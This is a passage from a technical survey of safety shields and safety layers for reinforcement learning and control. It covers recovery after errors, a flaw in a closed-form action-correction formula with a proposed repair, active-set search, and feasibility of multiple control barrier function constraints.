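| Bus rules 1, 2, 3 and 5 | no | 370 | 192 s | 1,405 | 62 s |
| Bus rules 1, 2, 4 and 5 | no | 101 | 3,993 s | 253 | 473 s |
| Bus rules 5, 6, 9 and 10 (largest version) | no | 4,648 | 1,081 s | 9,174 | 2,183 s |
| Response within 12 steps | yes | 753 | 6.3 s | 27,338 | 1,415 s |

The new shields usually have more states, although this matters less in a circuit, where each extra bit of memory doubles the number of states available. The computing times are mixed because the new method searches a larger game but uses a faster way of solving it. The new method was not worthwhile in the last row, because the older shield already handled bursts and the new one has 36 times as many states.

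Wakankar, Pandya and Matteplackel (2017) point out in *DCSYNTH* that the new method can also fail to find a shield when one exists. The method's shield has to copy the system's outputs until one breaks a rule, which may be too late. For example, it would have to let the water tank's valve open at 97 litres, so it could not guarantee safety and the algorithm would report that no shield exists. Bloem and colleagues avoid this by correcting any output that leaves the winning region.

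*Shield Synthesis for Real*, by Wu, Wang and colleagues, later extended the burst-error method to real-valued signals. An engine controller, for example, may have to keep the air-fuel ratio error below 0.2 in one mode and below 0.02 in another. A shield that treats these limits as unrelated yes-or-no conditions might require an error that is below 0.02 but not below 0.2. The extended method rules out such impossible corrections in advance.

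It also lets the algorithm ignore inputs and outputs that cannot occur. This is harmless when they are logically impossible, but engineers may also exclude others based on their own understanding of the system. If an excluded input or output does occur, the shield's proof does not cover what happens next, just as when a property is wrongly assumed valid.

### Restarting the counter

Bloem and colleagues suggest a simpler repair. If an error occurs while *c* is above 1, the monitor can set *c* back to *k* instead of entering the fail-safe state. The limit of *k* steps then runs from the most recent error. With *k* = 3 and errors at steps 10, 11 and 12, the shield may change outputs through step 14 and must return to copying at step 15 unless another error occurs.

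However, such a shield may be harder to find. In the original game, after a second error during recovery, the shield has to maintain only correctness. With a restarting counter, it must also be able to resume matching the system's outputs after any burst of errors. This may require a larger *k*, and for some specifications no value of *k* works.

### When even one error can disrupt the system indefinitely

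For some specifications, no *k*-stabilizing shield exists even if there is never a second error. Bloem and colleagues give an example with two output bits, in which the system must either output 10 forever or keep the first bit at 0 forever. If the system begins with 11, the shield must change this to either 10 or an output whose first bit is 0, and the system may then continue with the other option. The shield would then have to change every later output because of a single error.

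*Synthesis of Admissible Shields* (Humphrey, Könighofer and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this problem with a surveillance drone. A human operator and planning software send the drone from waypoint to waypoint, and a shield enforces rules such as leaving a restricted zone within two steps. The planner tells the drone to stay at waypoint 12, inside the zone, but the shield sends it to waypoint 15 instead. The planner continues as if the drone were at 12 and sends it to 13, which it cannot reach directly from 15. The shield has to choose another waypoint, and the drone may never catch up with the planner's commands.

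Their solution is called an admissible shield. If it can guarantee recovery within some number of steps whatever the system does, it uses a strategy that minimizes that number. Otherwise, it chooses the correction that allows the fastest recovery if the system's later outputs help. For example, if the drone is at 14 and the planner tells it to wait at 13, the drone can fly to 13 and follow the planner again.

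An admissible shield has no fail-safe state. Each new error restarts the recovery, and the monitor updates its set of candidate states to include every state that a correct output could have reached. Repeated errors can increase the uncertainty: in one three-state example, the first error leaves two candidates and a second leaves all three.

Correctness holds whatever the system does, but the shield may never return control if the system's outputs don't help. Humphrey and colleagues argue that recovery is likely in practice because an operator and planner are not trying to work against the shield. For a map with 15 waypoints, computing a shield took 12 seconds for the rule about reachable waypoints alone, and 690 seconds when they added the rule that the drone must return home when its battery is low. With the system's help, these shields could recover in five and seven steps respectively.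 None of the reported shields for this map covered all six of the drone's rules.

### Staying close to the system without counting errors

Wakankar and colleagues remove the violation monitor. Their shield has a hard requirement that the corrected output satisfy the specification, and a soft requirement that each output bit match the system's. At every step, the shield chooses an output that matches as many of the system's bits as possible while keeping it in the winning region. If the system's own output keeps it there, the shield copies that output.

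Earlier errors don't affect this choice, because the shield tracks only the state that its own outputs have produced. This also makes the shield much smaller. It has 14 states instead of 27,338 for the last specification in the table above, and 316 instead of 9,174 for the largest set of bus rules.

Choosing the closest output at each step can lead to more corrections later. In the example from Wu and colleagues, the outputs 01 and 10 each differ from the forbidden 11 by one bit, so a shield that considers only distance could choose either. But 10 is the better choice because it leads to state 0, which forbids fewer outputs than state 1.

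Pandya and Wakankar (2020), in *Specification and Optimal Reactive Synthesis of Run-time Enforcement Shields*, deal with this by looking ahead. Their shield minimizes the number of changed bits over a chosen number of future steps, averaged over all possible inputs. Engineers can combine this with a hard limit on changes. For example, they can require the shield to stop making changes within *k* steps once the system stops making errors, which amounts to a *k*-stabilizing shield without the fail-safe state. They can also allow at most *d* changes in any period with at most *e* errors. No shield can guarantee a limit of *k* consecutive changes regardless of the system's behaviour, because the system might make more than *k* errors in a row.

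They tested these limits on a specification that requires one signal to stay on until another occurs, within five steps. The table shows how often the shields left the system's output unchanged on random inputs.

| Hard limit on changes | No minimization | Minimizing changes in the current step | Looking ahead 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0% | 83.3% | 85.7% |
| Recovery limit *k* = 1 | 71.4% | 83.3% | 85.7% |
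| Recovery limit *k* = 3 | 59.8% | 83.3% | 85.7% |
| At most one change in any period with at most one error | 75.0% | 83.3% | 85.7% |

With minimization, the algorithm produced the same shield in every row, whatever the hard limit. Pandya and Wakankar note that this is not guaranteed for other specifications, so a hard limit is still useful when engineers need a firm bound. The percentages are a poor guide to how often a real system would need correction, because random inputs cause far more errors than a system that fails only occasionally would.

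### Timed shields and one-off faults

A later type of shield strengthens the single-violation assumption. *It's Time to Play Safe* (Bloem, Jensen and colleagues, 2020) covers constraints on the exact timing of events as well as their order, such as a requirement that a light stay on for between one and five seconds. After an error, the shield's state may differ from the system's, both in whether the light is on and in how long it has been on.

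These shields can guarantee recovery only from a transient error, one that happens once, with correct behaviour before and after it. Engineers describe the possible errors in advance with fault models, each made of two copies of the specification connected by a single error, such as a clock that resets when it should not. When an error occurs, the shield follows all the fault models at once and discards any that the system's later behaviour contradicts. It hands back control when the remaining models agree with the shield's own state, including all clock values.

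A system that makes two errors, or one error of a kind the engineers did not anticipate, fits none of these models, so the proof no longer guarantees recovery. The corrected outputs still satisfy the specification, because the proof of correctness applies to any system.

Covering every possible fault of a given type can require an exponential number of fault models. Some faults also make recovery impossible. For example, if a system never resets one of its clocks and an error changes that clock's value, the system's and the shield's values for that clock can never match again.

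The experiments in the same work use the basic version of the timed shield, without fault models, to keep a line of simulated cars at safe distances, so they do not test recovery. With ten cars, the unshielded controller crashed in 983 runs, and the shielded controllers never crashed. Shielding only after training gave higher rewards than shielding both during and after training.

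## Correcting an action when only one constraint is assumed to bind

Shields computed from games choose from a finite set of actions. Many machines take continuous actions, such as the torques of a robot arm, and a shield cannot list all the safe ones. Dalal and colleagues' safety layer instead corrects the policy's action with a formula that takes three lines of code, but the formula's proof assumes that at most one constraint is active.

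### The learned model and the quadratic program

The layer has to predict how an action will change each constrained quantity, such as a temperature or the distance to a wall. For each quantity *i*, Dalal and colleagues train a small neural network that takes the current state *s* and outputs a vector *g*ᵢ, called the gradient, with one entry for each component of the action. If *c*ᵢ(*s*) is the present value and *a* is the action, the prediction is

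next value ≈ *c*ᵢ(*s*) + *g*ᵢ · *a*.

The prediction is linear in the action, although *g*ᵢ can depend on the state in a complicated way. Keeping the quantity at or below a limit *C*ᵢ requires *g*ᵢ · *a* ≤ *b*ᵢ, where *b*ᵢ = *C*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ(*s*). For example, if a server room is at 24 °C, its limit is 27 °C, and the network estimates that each unit of action adds 2 °C, the constraint is 2*a* ≤ 3.

The networks learn from logs of single steps, which can come from any policy. In the experiments, 1,000 episodes of random actions per task and a network with ten hidden neurons were enough. Accuracy on the logs was a poor guide to safety. When each logged episode repeated a single random action, the predictions were more accurate but the resulting layer worked less well.

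Given a proposed action *p*, the layer looks for the corrected action *q* that solves

minimize ½|*q* − *p*|² subject to *g*ᵢ · *q* ≤ *b*ᵢ for every *i*.

This is a quadratic program, with a quadratic objective and linear constraints. Standard solvers can handle it, but they run an iterative algorithm at every step, and training has to pass gradients back through the result. A formula for the solution avoids both difficulties.

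### The optimality conditions and the formula

An action *q* solves the program exactly when there are numbers λᵢ, called multipliers, that satisfy four conditions together with *q*:

1. *q* = *p* − Σ λᵢ*g*ᵢ, so the correction is a combination of the gradients.
2. *g*ᵢ · *q* ≤ *b*ᵢ for every constraint.
3. λᵢ ≥ 0, so a constraint can push the action back inside its limit but never pull it outwards.
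4. λᵢ = 0 unless *g*ᵢ · *q* = *b*ᵢ, so only constraints that hold with equality contribute.

If only constraint *k* has a positive multiplier, condition 1 becomes *q* = *p* − λₖ*g*ₖ, and condition 4 requires *g*ₖ · *q* = *b*ₖ. Substituting the first equation into the second gives λₖ = (*g*ₖ · *p* − *b*ₖ) / |*g*ₖ|², which is the amount by which the proposal exceeds the limit, divided by the squared length of the gradient.

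It remains to work out which constraint is *k*. Dalal and colleagues apply the same expression to every constraint, replace negative results with 0, and choose the largest:

λᵢ = max(0, *g*ᵢ · *p* − *b*ᵢ) / |*g*ᵢ|², and *q* = *p* − λₖ*g*ₖ for the *k* with the largest λₖ.

They defend the assumption by pointing out that each obstacle has its own constraint and only one obstacle is closest at a time. This is a weak argument because a single step into the corner of a room can cross both walls' limits, even though one wall is usually a little closer. For systems in which several constraints are active at once, they suggest merging the constraints into one or, if at most *m* can be active, trying every combination of *m* constraints.

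### Tests with a ball and a spaceship

Dalal and colleagues tested the layer on the four simulated tasks they had used to test penalties. In two, the policy sets the velocity of a ball that has to follow a moving target inside an interval or a cube. In the other two, it fires the engines of a spaceship that has to reach a target between two parallel walls or inside a diamond of four walls. With ten random seeds per task, no episode with the safety layer ended in a violation. The layer also sped up learning, and only agents with the layer learned a good policy on the spaceship tasks.

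These tasks are a weak test of the assumption that only one constraint binds. In the interval and the corridor, the two limits lie in opposite directions, so no action can break both. Only the cube and the diamond have corners, where more than one limit can bind at once. The layer also enforces stricter limits than those used to count violations. It tries to keep each of the ball's coordinates between 0.1 and 0.9, but an episode ends only if the ball leaves the range from 0 to 1.

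### Three ways the formula goes wrong

If the limits are *a*₁ ≤ 1 and *a*₂ ≤ 1 and the proposed action is (3, 2), the multipliers are 2 and 1, since both gradients have length 1. The formula uses only the larger multiplier, so it corrects only the first component and returns (1, 2), which still violates the second limit. The correct action is (1, 1), where both constraints are active.

A safety margin can hide this failure. Suppose a ball is at (0.88, 0.88), with walls at 1 and a limit of 0.9 on each coordinate, and the policy proposes moving it by (0.05, 0.04) at every step. The formula corrects only the coordinate that would exceed its limit by more. At the first step that is the first coordinate, so the ball moves to (0.90, 0.92). At the next step it is the second, so the ball moves to (0.95, 0.90). The ball then alternates between (0.90, 0.94) and (0.95, 0.90), exceeding one limit at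 every step but staying at least 0.05 from the walls. Something similar may have happened in the corners of the cube, where Dalal and colleagues saw no problems.

The formula also fails in cases like the robot's radio example, where the proposal breaks only one constraint but two are active at the nearest permitted action. Let the constraints be *a*₁ ≤ 0 and *a*₂ − *a*₁ ≤ 1, and let the policy propose (1, 1.5). The proposal satisfies the second constraint, since 1.5 − 1 is 0.5. Correcting for the first gives (0, 1.5), which breaks the second because the difference is now 1.5. The nearest permitted action is (0, 1), with multipliers 1.5 and 0.5. The formula gives the second constraint a multiplier of 0 because it evaluates the constraints only at the proposal, not at the corrected action.

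In both of these cases two constraints are active, so the proof doesn't apply. A further case satisfies the assumption, and the formula still fails. The action is a single number, the limits are 0.1*a* ≤ 0.1 and *a* ≤ 0.5, and the policy proposes 2. The nearest permitted action is 0.5. There 0.1*a* is 0.05, well within its limit, so only the second constraint is active. But the formula computes these multipliers:

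- for 0.1*a* ≤ 0.1, (0.2 − 0.1) / 0.1² = 10;
- for *a* ≤ 0.5, (2 − 0.5) / 1² = 1.5.

It picks the first constraint and returns 2 − 10 × 0.1 = 1, which is twice the permitted value.

### The error in the proof and a repair

Dalal and colleagues reason that an inactive constraint *i* is satisfied at the corrected action, so *g*ᵢ · *q* − *b*ᵢ is negative. From this they conclude that their formula gives the constraint a multiplier of 0. But the formula contains the proposed action *p* instead of *q*. Since *p* = *q* + λₖ*g*ₖ, the two expressions differ:

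*g*ᵢ · *p* − *b*ᵢ = (*g*ᵢ · *q* − *b*ᵢ) + λₖ(*g*ᵢ · *g*ₖ).

For the limit 0.1*a* ≤ 0.1 in the last example, this gives 0.1 = −0.05 + 0.15, so the corrected action satisfies a limit that the proposed action violates. The conclusion holds when *g*ᵢ · *g*ₖ is zero or negative. When two constraints restrict the action in similar directions, an inactive constraint can have a positive multiplier, which is sometimes the largest of all the multipliers.

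The result therefore depends on the choice of units. If the constraint 0.1*a* ≤ 0.1 is rewritten as the equivalent *a* ≤ 1, its multiplier falls from 10 to 1, and the formula picks the right constraint and returns 0.5. In the ball tasks every constraint is a distance in the same units, so the gradients should have similar lengths and the error should be rare. The error is more likely in a cooling plant with one limit in degrees and another in pascals.

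There appears to be no published correction of this step. The following repair is an original derivation, though a short one. Instead of the largest multiplier, the layer should choose the largest product of multiplier and gradient length:

λᵢ|*g*ᵢ| = max(0, *g*ᵢ · *p* − *b*ᵢ) / |*g*ᵢ|.

This is the straight-line distance from the proposal to the nearest action that satisfies constraint *i*, and it doesn't change with the units. If only constraint *k* is active, the rule finds the right answer for these reasons:

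1. The right answer *q* is the nearest action that satisfies constraint *k*, so its distance from *p* is λₖ|*g*ₖ|.
2. *q* also satisfies every other constraint *i*, so the nearest action that satisfies *i* cannot be farther from *p* than *q* is.
3. No other constraint can therefore have a larger distance than *k*. If one has the same distance, *q* is its nearest action too, and choosing it gives the same answer.

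In the last example the distances are 1 and 1.5, so the rule picks *a* ≤ 0.5 and returns 0.5. It still wrongly returns (1, 2) and (0, 1.5) in the other two examples, where two constraints are active. Checking the corrected action against every constraint catches those errors. If the action satisfies them all, it must be the right answer, because no permitted action can be closer than the nearest action that satisfies constraint *k* alone. If it breaks a constraint, then either at least two constraints are active or no permitted action exists, and the layer needs another method.

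The original formula is correct when there is only one constraint, because there is no need to choose which one binds. *Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Backward Value Functions* (Satija, Amortila and Pineau, 2020) uses it to limit the expected total cost of an episode. The method adds an estimate of the cost so far to an estimate of the cost still to come, and corrects the action if the sum is too high. *SafeRL-Kit* (2022), a toolkit for testing safe learning methods on simulated driving, also has a single cost signal, which combines several hazards. This moves the difficulty into the learned model, which has to describe an action's effect on all the hazards with one gradient.

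### Correcting every violated constraint

An obvious extension is to correct all the violated constraints together. Let *G* be the matrix whose rows are their gradients, and let *e* be the vector of amounts by which the proposal exceeds their limits. Treating each violated limit as an equation gives

λ = (*GG*ᵀ)⁻¹*e* and *q* = *p* − *G*ᵀλ.

Goel (2026) shows in *Exactness Certificates for Closed-Form CBF Safety-Filter Projections* that, as long as none of the gradients is a combination of the others, this is the right answer exactly when *q* satisfies all the constraints, including those the proposal already met, and no multiplier is negative.

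The method changes the proposal (3, 2) to (1, 1), which passes both tests. Goel proves that the method always works if all the constraints' gradients are at right angles to one another. It changes (1, 1.5) to (0, 1.5), which fails the first test. The gradients in this case are (1, 0) and (−1, 1), and their dot product is −1, so moving the action back from one limit pushes it towards the other. When a proposal breaks a single constraint, the correction is safe if that constraint's gradient has no negative dot product with any other constraint's gradient.

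The warehouse robot proposed (1.5, 1), with a wall limit of *a* ≤ 1 and a battery limit of *a* + *b* ≤ 1. Treating both limits as binding gives (1, 0), with a multiplier of −0.5 for the wall. The negative multiplier means that the layer is holding the robot against the wall limit unnecessarily. The action (1, 0) is 1.12 metres from the proposal, while the closest safe action, (0.75, 0.25), is 1.06 metres away. The layer's correction is therefore still safe, but it interferes more than it needs to.

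Goel found the same kind of error in a simulation of an object steering past two round obstacles. For part of the run, correcting both violated constraints gave a safe action, but not the closest safe action. The constraints come from control barrier functions, which engineers define over the state to be zero or positive wherever the system is safe. The method limits how fast such a function may fall as it approaches zero. For many machines this limit is linear in the action, which gives the same quadratic program, usually with an engineer's model in place of a learned one.

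### Formulas for two constraints

A Stewart platform is a plate moved by six legs of adjustable length, used in flight simulators, for example. Cinun, Tamba and colleagues (2025), in *Design and Experimental Validation of Closed-Form CBF-Based Safe Control for Stewart Platform*, merge all the platform's position limits into one constraint and all its velocity limits into another. Their formula has four cases: the proposed forces break neither constraint, only the position constraint, only the velocity constraint, or both. In the last case, it corrects for both together.

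Cinun and colleagues say that this is equivalent to solving the quadratic program with those two constraints, but they choose the case by which constraints are violated, whereas the solution depends on which are active. If only one is violated, the formula corrects it without checking whether the result violates the other, so it would return (0, 1.5) for the proposal (1, 1.5). If both are violated and their gradients are parallel, as with 0.1*a* ≤ 0.1 and *a* ≤ 0.5, the matrix *GG*ᵀ has no inverse and the formula gives no answer. They state when the parallel case arises but do not identify the missing check.

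On the real platform, the formula averaged 0.58 milliseconds when it had to intervene, compared with 4.98 for a solver. The longest times were 2.4 and 13.7 milliseconds, respectively. Both methods kept the platform within its limits, which the same controller exceeded without them. But the tests used only upper limits, and each new command raised the target along only one axis, so they may rarely have reached the cases where the formula fails.

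*A Closed-Form Dual-Barrier CBF Safety Filter for Holonomic Robots* (Paudel, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for a small drone that includes the missing checks. The drone must keep its distance both from known obstacles and from areas it has not yet mapped. If the proposed velocity breaks one constraint, the filter corrects the velocity for that constraint and checks the result against the other. If that check fails, or if the proposed velocity breaks both constraints, the filter solves for both together. A negative multiplier means that one of the two is not active, and the filter then corrects only for the other. If the gradients are parallel, a fallback loosens both limits slightly. The example with a single number would not need this fallback, because correcting for *a* ≤ 0.5 alone already satisfies both constraints.

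The drone touched no obstacles in several indoor flights. After correcting the velocity, the filter also scales it down if it exceeds a maximum speed. This is safe while the drone is outside both safety margins, because standing still is then permitted, as is any velocity between zero and the corrected one. A drone already inside a margin may need to leave faster than the maximum speed allows.

### Searching through the possible active sets

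With more constraints, the layer can try each possible set of active constraints in turn. For each set it solves the equations above, with *G* and *e* containing only the constraints in that set, and accepts the result if it satisfies every constraint and has no negative multiplier. These are the steps for the proposal (1, 1.5):

| Constraints treated as active | Resulting action | Multipliers | Outcome |
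|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1.5) | – | breaks *a*₁ ≤ 0 |
| *a*₁ ≤ 0 | (0, 1.5) | 1 | breaks *a*₂ − *a*₁ ≤ 1 |
| *a*₂ − *a*₁ ≤ 1 | (0.75, 1.75) | −0.25 | negative multiplier |
| Both | (0, 1) | 1.5 and 0.5 | accepted |

The search skips any set in which one gradient is a combination of the others, so parallel gradients cause no problems. It always finds the right answer if a permitted action exists. The next table compares it with the other rules, with the right answers in bold.

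| Rule | Proposal (3, 2) | Proposal (1, 1.5) | Proposal 2 | Robot's proposal (1.5, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the constraint with the largest multiplier | (1, 2) | (0, 1.5) | 1 | **(0.75, 0.25)** |
| Correct the constraint with the largest distance | (1, 2) | (0, 1.5) | **0.5** | **(0.75, 0.25)** |
| Correct all violated constraints | **(1, 1)** | (0, 1.5) | no answer | (1, 0) |
| Two-constraint formula with both checks | **(1, 1)** | **(0, 1)** | needs the fallback | **(0.75, 0.25)** |
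| Search all active sets | **(1, 1)** | **(0, 1)** | **0.5** | **(0.75, 0.25)** |

In a space of *m* dimensions, at most *m* gradients can be independent, so the search can be limited to sets of at most *m* constraints. Five constraints on a three-dimensional action give 1 + 5 + 10 + 10 = 26 candidates. The number of candidates grows quickly with both the number of constraints and the dimension. Thirty constraints give 4,526 candidates in three dimensions and 768,212 in six.

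Goel reduces the average computation time by first correcting the action for all the violated constraints and searching only if the result fails a test. In the simulation with two obstacles, this took an average of 17 microseconds per step, compared with 658 for a standard solver. The two methods' actions differed by less than one part in a million. The longest step took 3.8 milliseconds, about a fifth of the solver's longest, so the advantage is smaller for a system that has to meet a deadline at every step.

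The active set also tends to stay the same from one step to the next. Mestres, Mousavi and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation*, use the previous step's set as a first guess, apply the two tests, and search again only if the guess fails. In a simulation of an aircraft with limits on its roll and yaw rates, the program searched at only 8 of 3,000 steps. The answer is exact at every step because the tests reject any wrong guess. A fast or erratic policy would presumably need more searches, which would slow the method down.

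They also compared a full search with a widely used solver on 500 random programs of each size. The search was faster when actions had many dimensions and few constraints, and the solver was faster in the opposite case. Solvers also have other drawbacks. Aircraft engineers would have to certify the solver for all possible flight conditions, and it may fail to finish in time. Training often runs thousands of simulations in parallel, and each would have to solve its own program at every step.

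### Five constraints on a drone

*CALOS* (Cesareo, Mengozzi and colleagues, 2026) uses the 26-candidate search to keep a simulated four-rotor drone from tilting too far. Four constraints limit the drone's predicted roll and pitch to 60 degrees in either direction. A fifth requires a combined measure of tilt error and rotation speed to fall at a set rate. The policy proposes three torques, and the layer finds the nearest torques that satisfy all five constraints. A faster version approximates the answer with repeated small corrections.

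They compared these layers with one that handles only the tilt limits, and with a sequence that corrects the tilt, scales the torques down to satisfy the fifth constraint, and checks the tilt again. The table gives the average sideways error on a circular path not used to train the policies. It also gives the largest roll angle and the longest violation when the drone started far from its usual training path.

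| Layer | Error on the circle | Largest roll | Longest violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.165 m | 117° | 6 steps |
| Tilt limits only | 0.040 m | 69° | 3 steps |
| One correction after another | 0.352 m | 175° | 14 steps |
| All five together, approximate | 0.043 m | 72° | 3 steps |
| All five together, exact | 0.042 m | 100° | 9 steps |

On all three measures, correcting the action for one constraint after another did worse than using no safety layer. When the drone is far off course, the scaling step reduces the torques almost to zero, when the drone needs them most. Correcting for all the constraints together avoids this, because the layer can reduce the harmful part of the torque and keep the rest.

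The exact layer prevented roll violations when the drone started on its training path, but it was not safe after the difficult start. Cesareo and colleagues conclude that violations lasted at most 3 steps, which is true of the approximate version but not of the exact one. The search found a solution every time, so an empty set of permitted actions cannot be the cause. A more likely explanation is that the program doesn't limit the torques, so its solution may require more torque than the motors can deliver. The tilt predictions are also approximate, and solving the program exactly guarantees only that the computed action satisfies the predicted constraints. The comparison between layers is a little uncertain because a separate policy was trained with each. The paper gives no computing times for the search.

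### Using a general solver

Sheebaelhamd, Zisis and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems with Continuous Action Spaces*, keep the learned model of Dalal and colleagues but replace their formula with a solver. They argue that with several agents more than one constraint is always active, because if A is about to hit B, then B is about to hit A. But those two constraints describe the same collision, so correcting one should correct the other. The stronger case is an agent that is close to two others at once and has to avoid both.

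In the experiments, three agents had to reach their targets without colliding. Under normal conditions, there were no collisions during or after training. With random disturbances, the solver prevented only 42% of the collisions that occurred in training without a layer. When agents could start in unsafe positions, it prevented 84%. It failed to prevent the rest partly because sometimes no action satisfied every constraint. This happened in 57% of episodes with disturbances and 21% of those with unsafe starts. A version that could loosen the limits, with a penalty for doing so, prevented about 98% of collisions in both tests.

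The training algorithm also adds exploration noise after the solver has corrected the action. The agents therefore take a slightly different action from the one the solver returned, and the proof that the solver's action satisfies the constraints does not cover it.

*FISAR* (2020), a method for correcting updates to a policy's parameters, also rejects searching for the single active constraint, which it calls "troublesome and possibly inefficient". With the distance rule, the search is neither troublesome nor inefficient if only one constraint is active. The solver becomes necessary when several constraints are active and there are too many candidate sets to search.

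### Merging the constraints

The remaining approach combines the constraints into one so that the original formula applies. Dalal and colleagues suggest training a single network to predict the distance to the nearest wall. In a rough test, this worked about as well as separate constraints, but the test used the ball in an interval, which has no corners. Near a corner, a prediction that is linear in the action has only one gradient, so it cannot represent both walls. If it uses the first wall's gradient in the (3, 2) example, the correction is again (1, 2).

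Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Constraint Safe Reinforcement Learning via Closed-form Solution for Log-Sum-Exp Approximation*, merge control barrier functions instead. If *h*₁ to *h*ₙ are the separate functions, the merged one is

*h* = −(1/κ) ln(e^(−κ*h*₁) + … + e^(−κ*h*ₙ)).

This is a smooth version of the minimum. It never exceeds the smallest *h*ᵢ, so keeping *h* at or above zero keeps every *h*ᵢ there too. The gap between *h* and the smallest *h*ᵢ is at most ln(*n*)/κ. The gradient of *h* is a weighted average of the separate gradients, with the most weight on the constraints closest to failing, so several constraints can influence one correction.

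Merging the constraints makes the correction more cautious. Suppose a robot has one wall a metre to its east and another a metre to its north, and its speed towards each wall, in metres per second, may not exceed its distance from that wall in metres. This limits the robot to 1 metre per second in each direction, as in the (3, 2) example. With κ = 2, the merged constraint is *a*₁ + *a*₂ ≤ 1.31, and the nearest velocity to (3, 2) is (1.15, 0.15). The robot will not hit either wall, because the merged limit tightens as it gets closer. But its northward speed drops to 0.15 metres per second, while the exact answer of (1, 1) would have allowed 1 metre per second.

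Merging can also rule out safe places. In the middle of a corridor, the distances to the two walls are equal, and the merged function is smaller than either by ln(2)/κ. With κ = 2, it is negative everywhere in a corridor less than 0.69 metres wide, however small the robot. At the exact centre the two gradients also cancel, so the formula gives no direction for the correction and leaves the action unchanged. A larger κ reduces the lost space but makes the gradient change more abruptly. Mestres and colleagues warn more generally that merged constraints can shrink the safe region and do not guarantee that a permitted action exists.

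In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, an agent had to reach a target among three obstacles. It had no collisions in 1,000 training episodes or in 200 trials afterwards. They also measured the average time per training step against two solvers that allow gradients to pass through them:

| Method | 3 constraints | 10 constraints | 30 constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged constraint and formula | 0.018 s | 0.024 s | 0.043 s |
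| Batch solver | 0.13 s | 0.25 s | 0.40 s |
| General convex solver | 0.84 s | 1.45 s | 2.26 s |

As constraints are added, the formula's speed advantage over the batch solver grows from about 7 times to 9 times, but the possible loss of space grows too. With κ = 2, the merged function can fall below the true minimum by up to 0.55 with 3 constraints and by up to 1.70 with 30. For 10 and 30 constraints, the published results give only computing times, not how often the agent still reached its target.

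## When each constraint can be met but not all together

A safety layer can find the nearest permitted action only if one exists. Sometimes none does, even though each constraint comes with a proof that the system can always satisfy it. This can happen with control barrier functions because their main theorem covers one constraint at a time.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function *h* is zero or positive in safe states and negative elsewhere. For a robot near a wall, *h* can be the distance left before the robot reaches its closest permitted position. The controller must choose an input *u*, such as a speed or a force, for which

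rate of change of *h* ≥ −α*h*,

where α is a positive constant that the engineer picks. If α is 1, a robot with 2 metres left may approach the wall at up to 2 metres per second, and at the limit it may not approach at all. When the condition is linear in *u*, a safety filter finds the nearest permitted input with the same quadratic program as a safety layer.

Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019) set out the main theorem in *Control Barrier Functions*. It applies if every state has at least one available input that satisfies the inequality and the gradient of *h* does not vanish on the boundary of the safe set. Any controller that always picks such an input, and whose output does not change too abruptly with the state, then keeps the system safe forever, because *h* can fall no faster than *h*(0)*e*^(−α*t*), which never drops below zero. If a disturbance pushes the system out of the safe set,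 *h* becomes negative and the inequality makes it rise again.

Many machines control their acceleration, which affects the distance to a wall only after a delay. Engineers then apply the same idea twice, which gives

*h*″ + (λ₁ + λ₂)*h*′ + λ₁λ₂*h* ≥ 0,

where *h*′ and *h*″ are the first and second rates of change and λ₁ and λ₂ are positive constants. The guarantee holds only if *h* and *h*′ + λ₁*h* are both zero or positive at the start.

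### Why the theorem does not extend to several constraints

Mousavi, Tan and Ames (2026) point out in *From Vertices to Convex Hulls* that the definition of a control barrier function applies to each constraint separately. It does not guarantee that a single input satisfies several constraints at once, just as one shield can permit only L and another only R, leaving no action that both permit.

Suppose a robot is in an aisle between two vehicles. It can move at any speed *u* from −1 to 1 metre per second, where positive speeds are forwards. The vehicle behind is moving forwards at 1 metre per second and is 0.5 metres beyond the minimum distance. The vehicle ahead is reversing towards the robot at 0.6 metres per second and is 0.4 metres beyond the minimum distance. In this example, α is 1.

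- The rear gap changes at a rate of *u* − 1, which must be at least −0.5, so *u* ≥ 0.5.
- The front gap changes at a rate of −0.6 − *u*, which must be at least −0.4, so *u* ≤ −0.2.

The robot can satisfy either condition but not both. The slack of a condition is the amount by which an input satisfies it, and is negative if the input falls short. At *u* = 0.5 the slacks are 0 and −0.7, and at *u* = −0.2 they are −0.7 and 0. The best compromise is *u* = 0.15, where both are −0.35. A faster robot would do no better, because the two gaps together close at 1.6 metres per second whatever the robot does, and the conditions allow a total of only 0.9.

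### The joint-feasibility margin

Yang and He (2026), in *Joint-Feasibility Margin Feedback for Bounded-Input Second-Order Control Barrier Functions*, use the largest common slack to measure how close a system is to such a conflict. If condition *i* is *c*ᵢ · *u* ≥ βᵢ and *U* is the set of available inputs, the joint-feasibility margin is

γ = max over *u* in *U* of the smallest *c*ᵢ · *u* − βᵢ.

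An input that satisfies all the conditions exists if and only if γ is zero or positive. Tan and Dimarogonas (2022) had already used the same quantity in *Compatibility checking of multiple control barrier functions for input constrained systems* to check a grid of states in advance, whereas Yang and He calculate it while the system is running.

The margin can also be written in a second form, called its dual, which identifies the conflicting constraints. The derivation has three steps:

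1. The smallest of several numbers is also their smallest weighted average, because the average is lowest when all the weight is on the smallest number. The margin is therefore a maximum over inputs of a minimum over weights μᵢ, which are zero or positive and add up to 1.
2. The weighted average is linear in the input and linear in the weights. If *U* is closed, bounded and convex, the minimax theorem allows the maximum and minimum to change places.
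3. For fixed weights, the best input is the one that goes furthest in the direction Σμᵢ*c*ᵢ. Let σ(*z*) be the largest value of *z* · *u* that any available input can reach.

The result is

γ = min over μ of [σ(Σμᵢ*c*ᵢ) − Σμᵢβᵢ].

The first term is the largest value the inputs can give a weighted combination of the constraints, and the second is the value that combination requires. If the second exceeds the first for at least one choice of weights, no input satisfies all the constraints. The constraints with positive weights at the minimum are the ones in conflict.

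For the robot between the vehicles, a weight of μ on the rear gap and 1 − μ on the front gap gives a combined margin of |2μ − 1| − 0.2 − 0.3μ. Its minimum is −0.35, at μ = 0.5. Putting all the weight on one gap gives that gap's own margin, 0.5 for the rear and 0.8 for the front. An added speed limit of 0.9 metres per second would get zero weight, because the best compromise, 0.15 metres per second, is well within it.

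The units of the constraints affect the size of the margin but not its sign. Yang and He scale each *c*ᵢ to length 1, so their margins are in metres per second squared.

### A drone flying away from two radio stations

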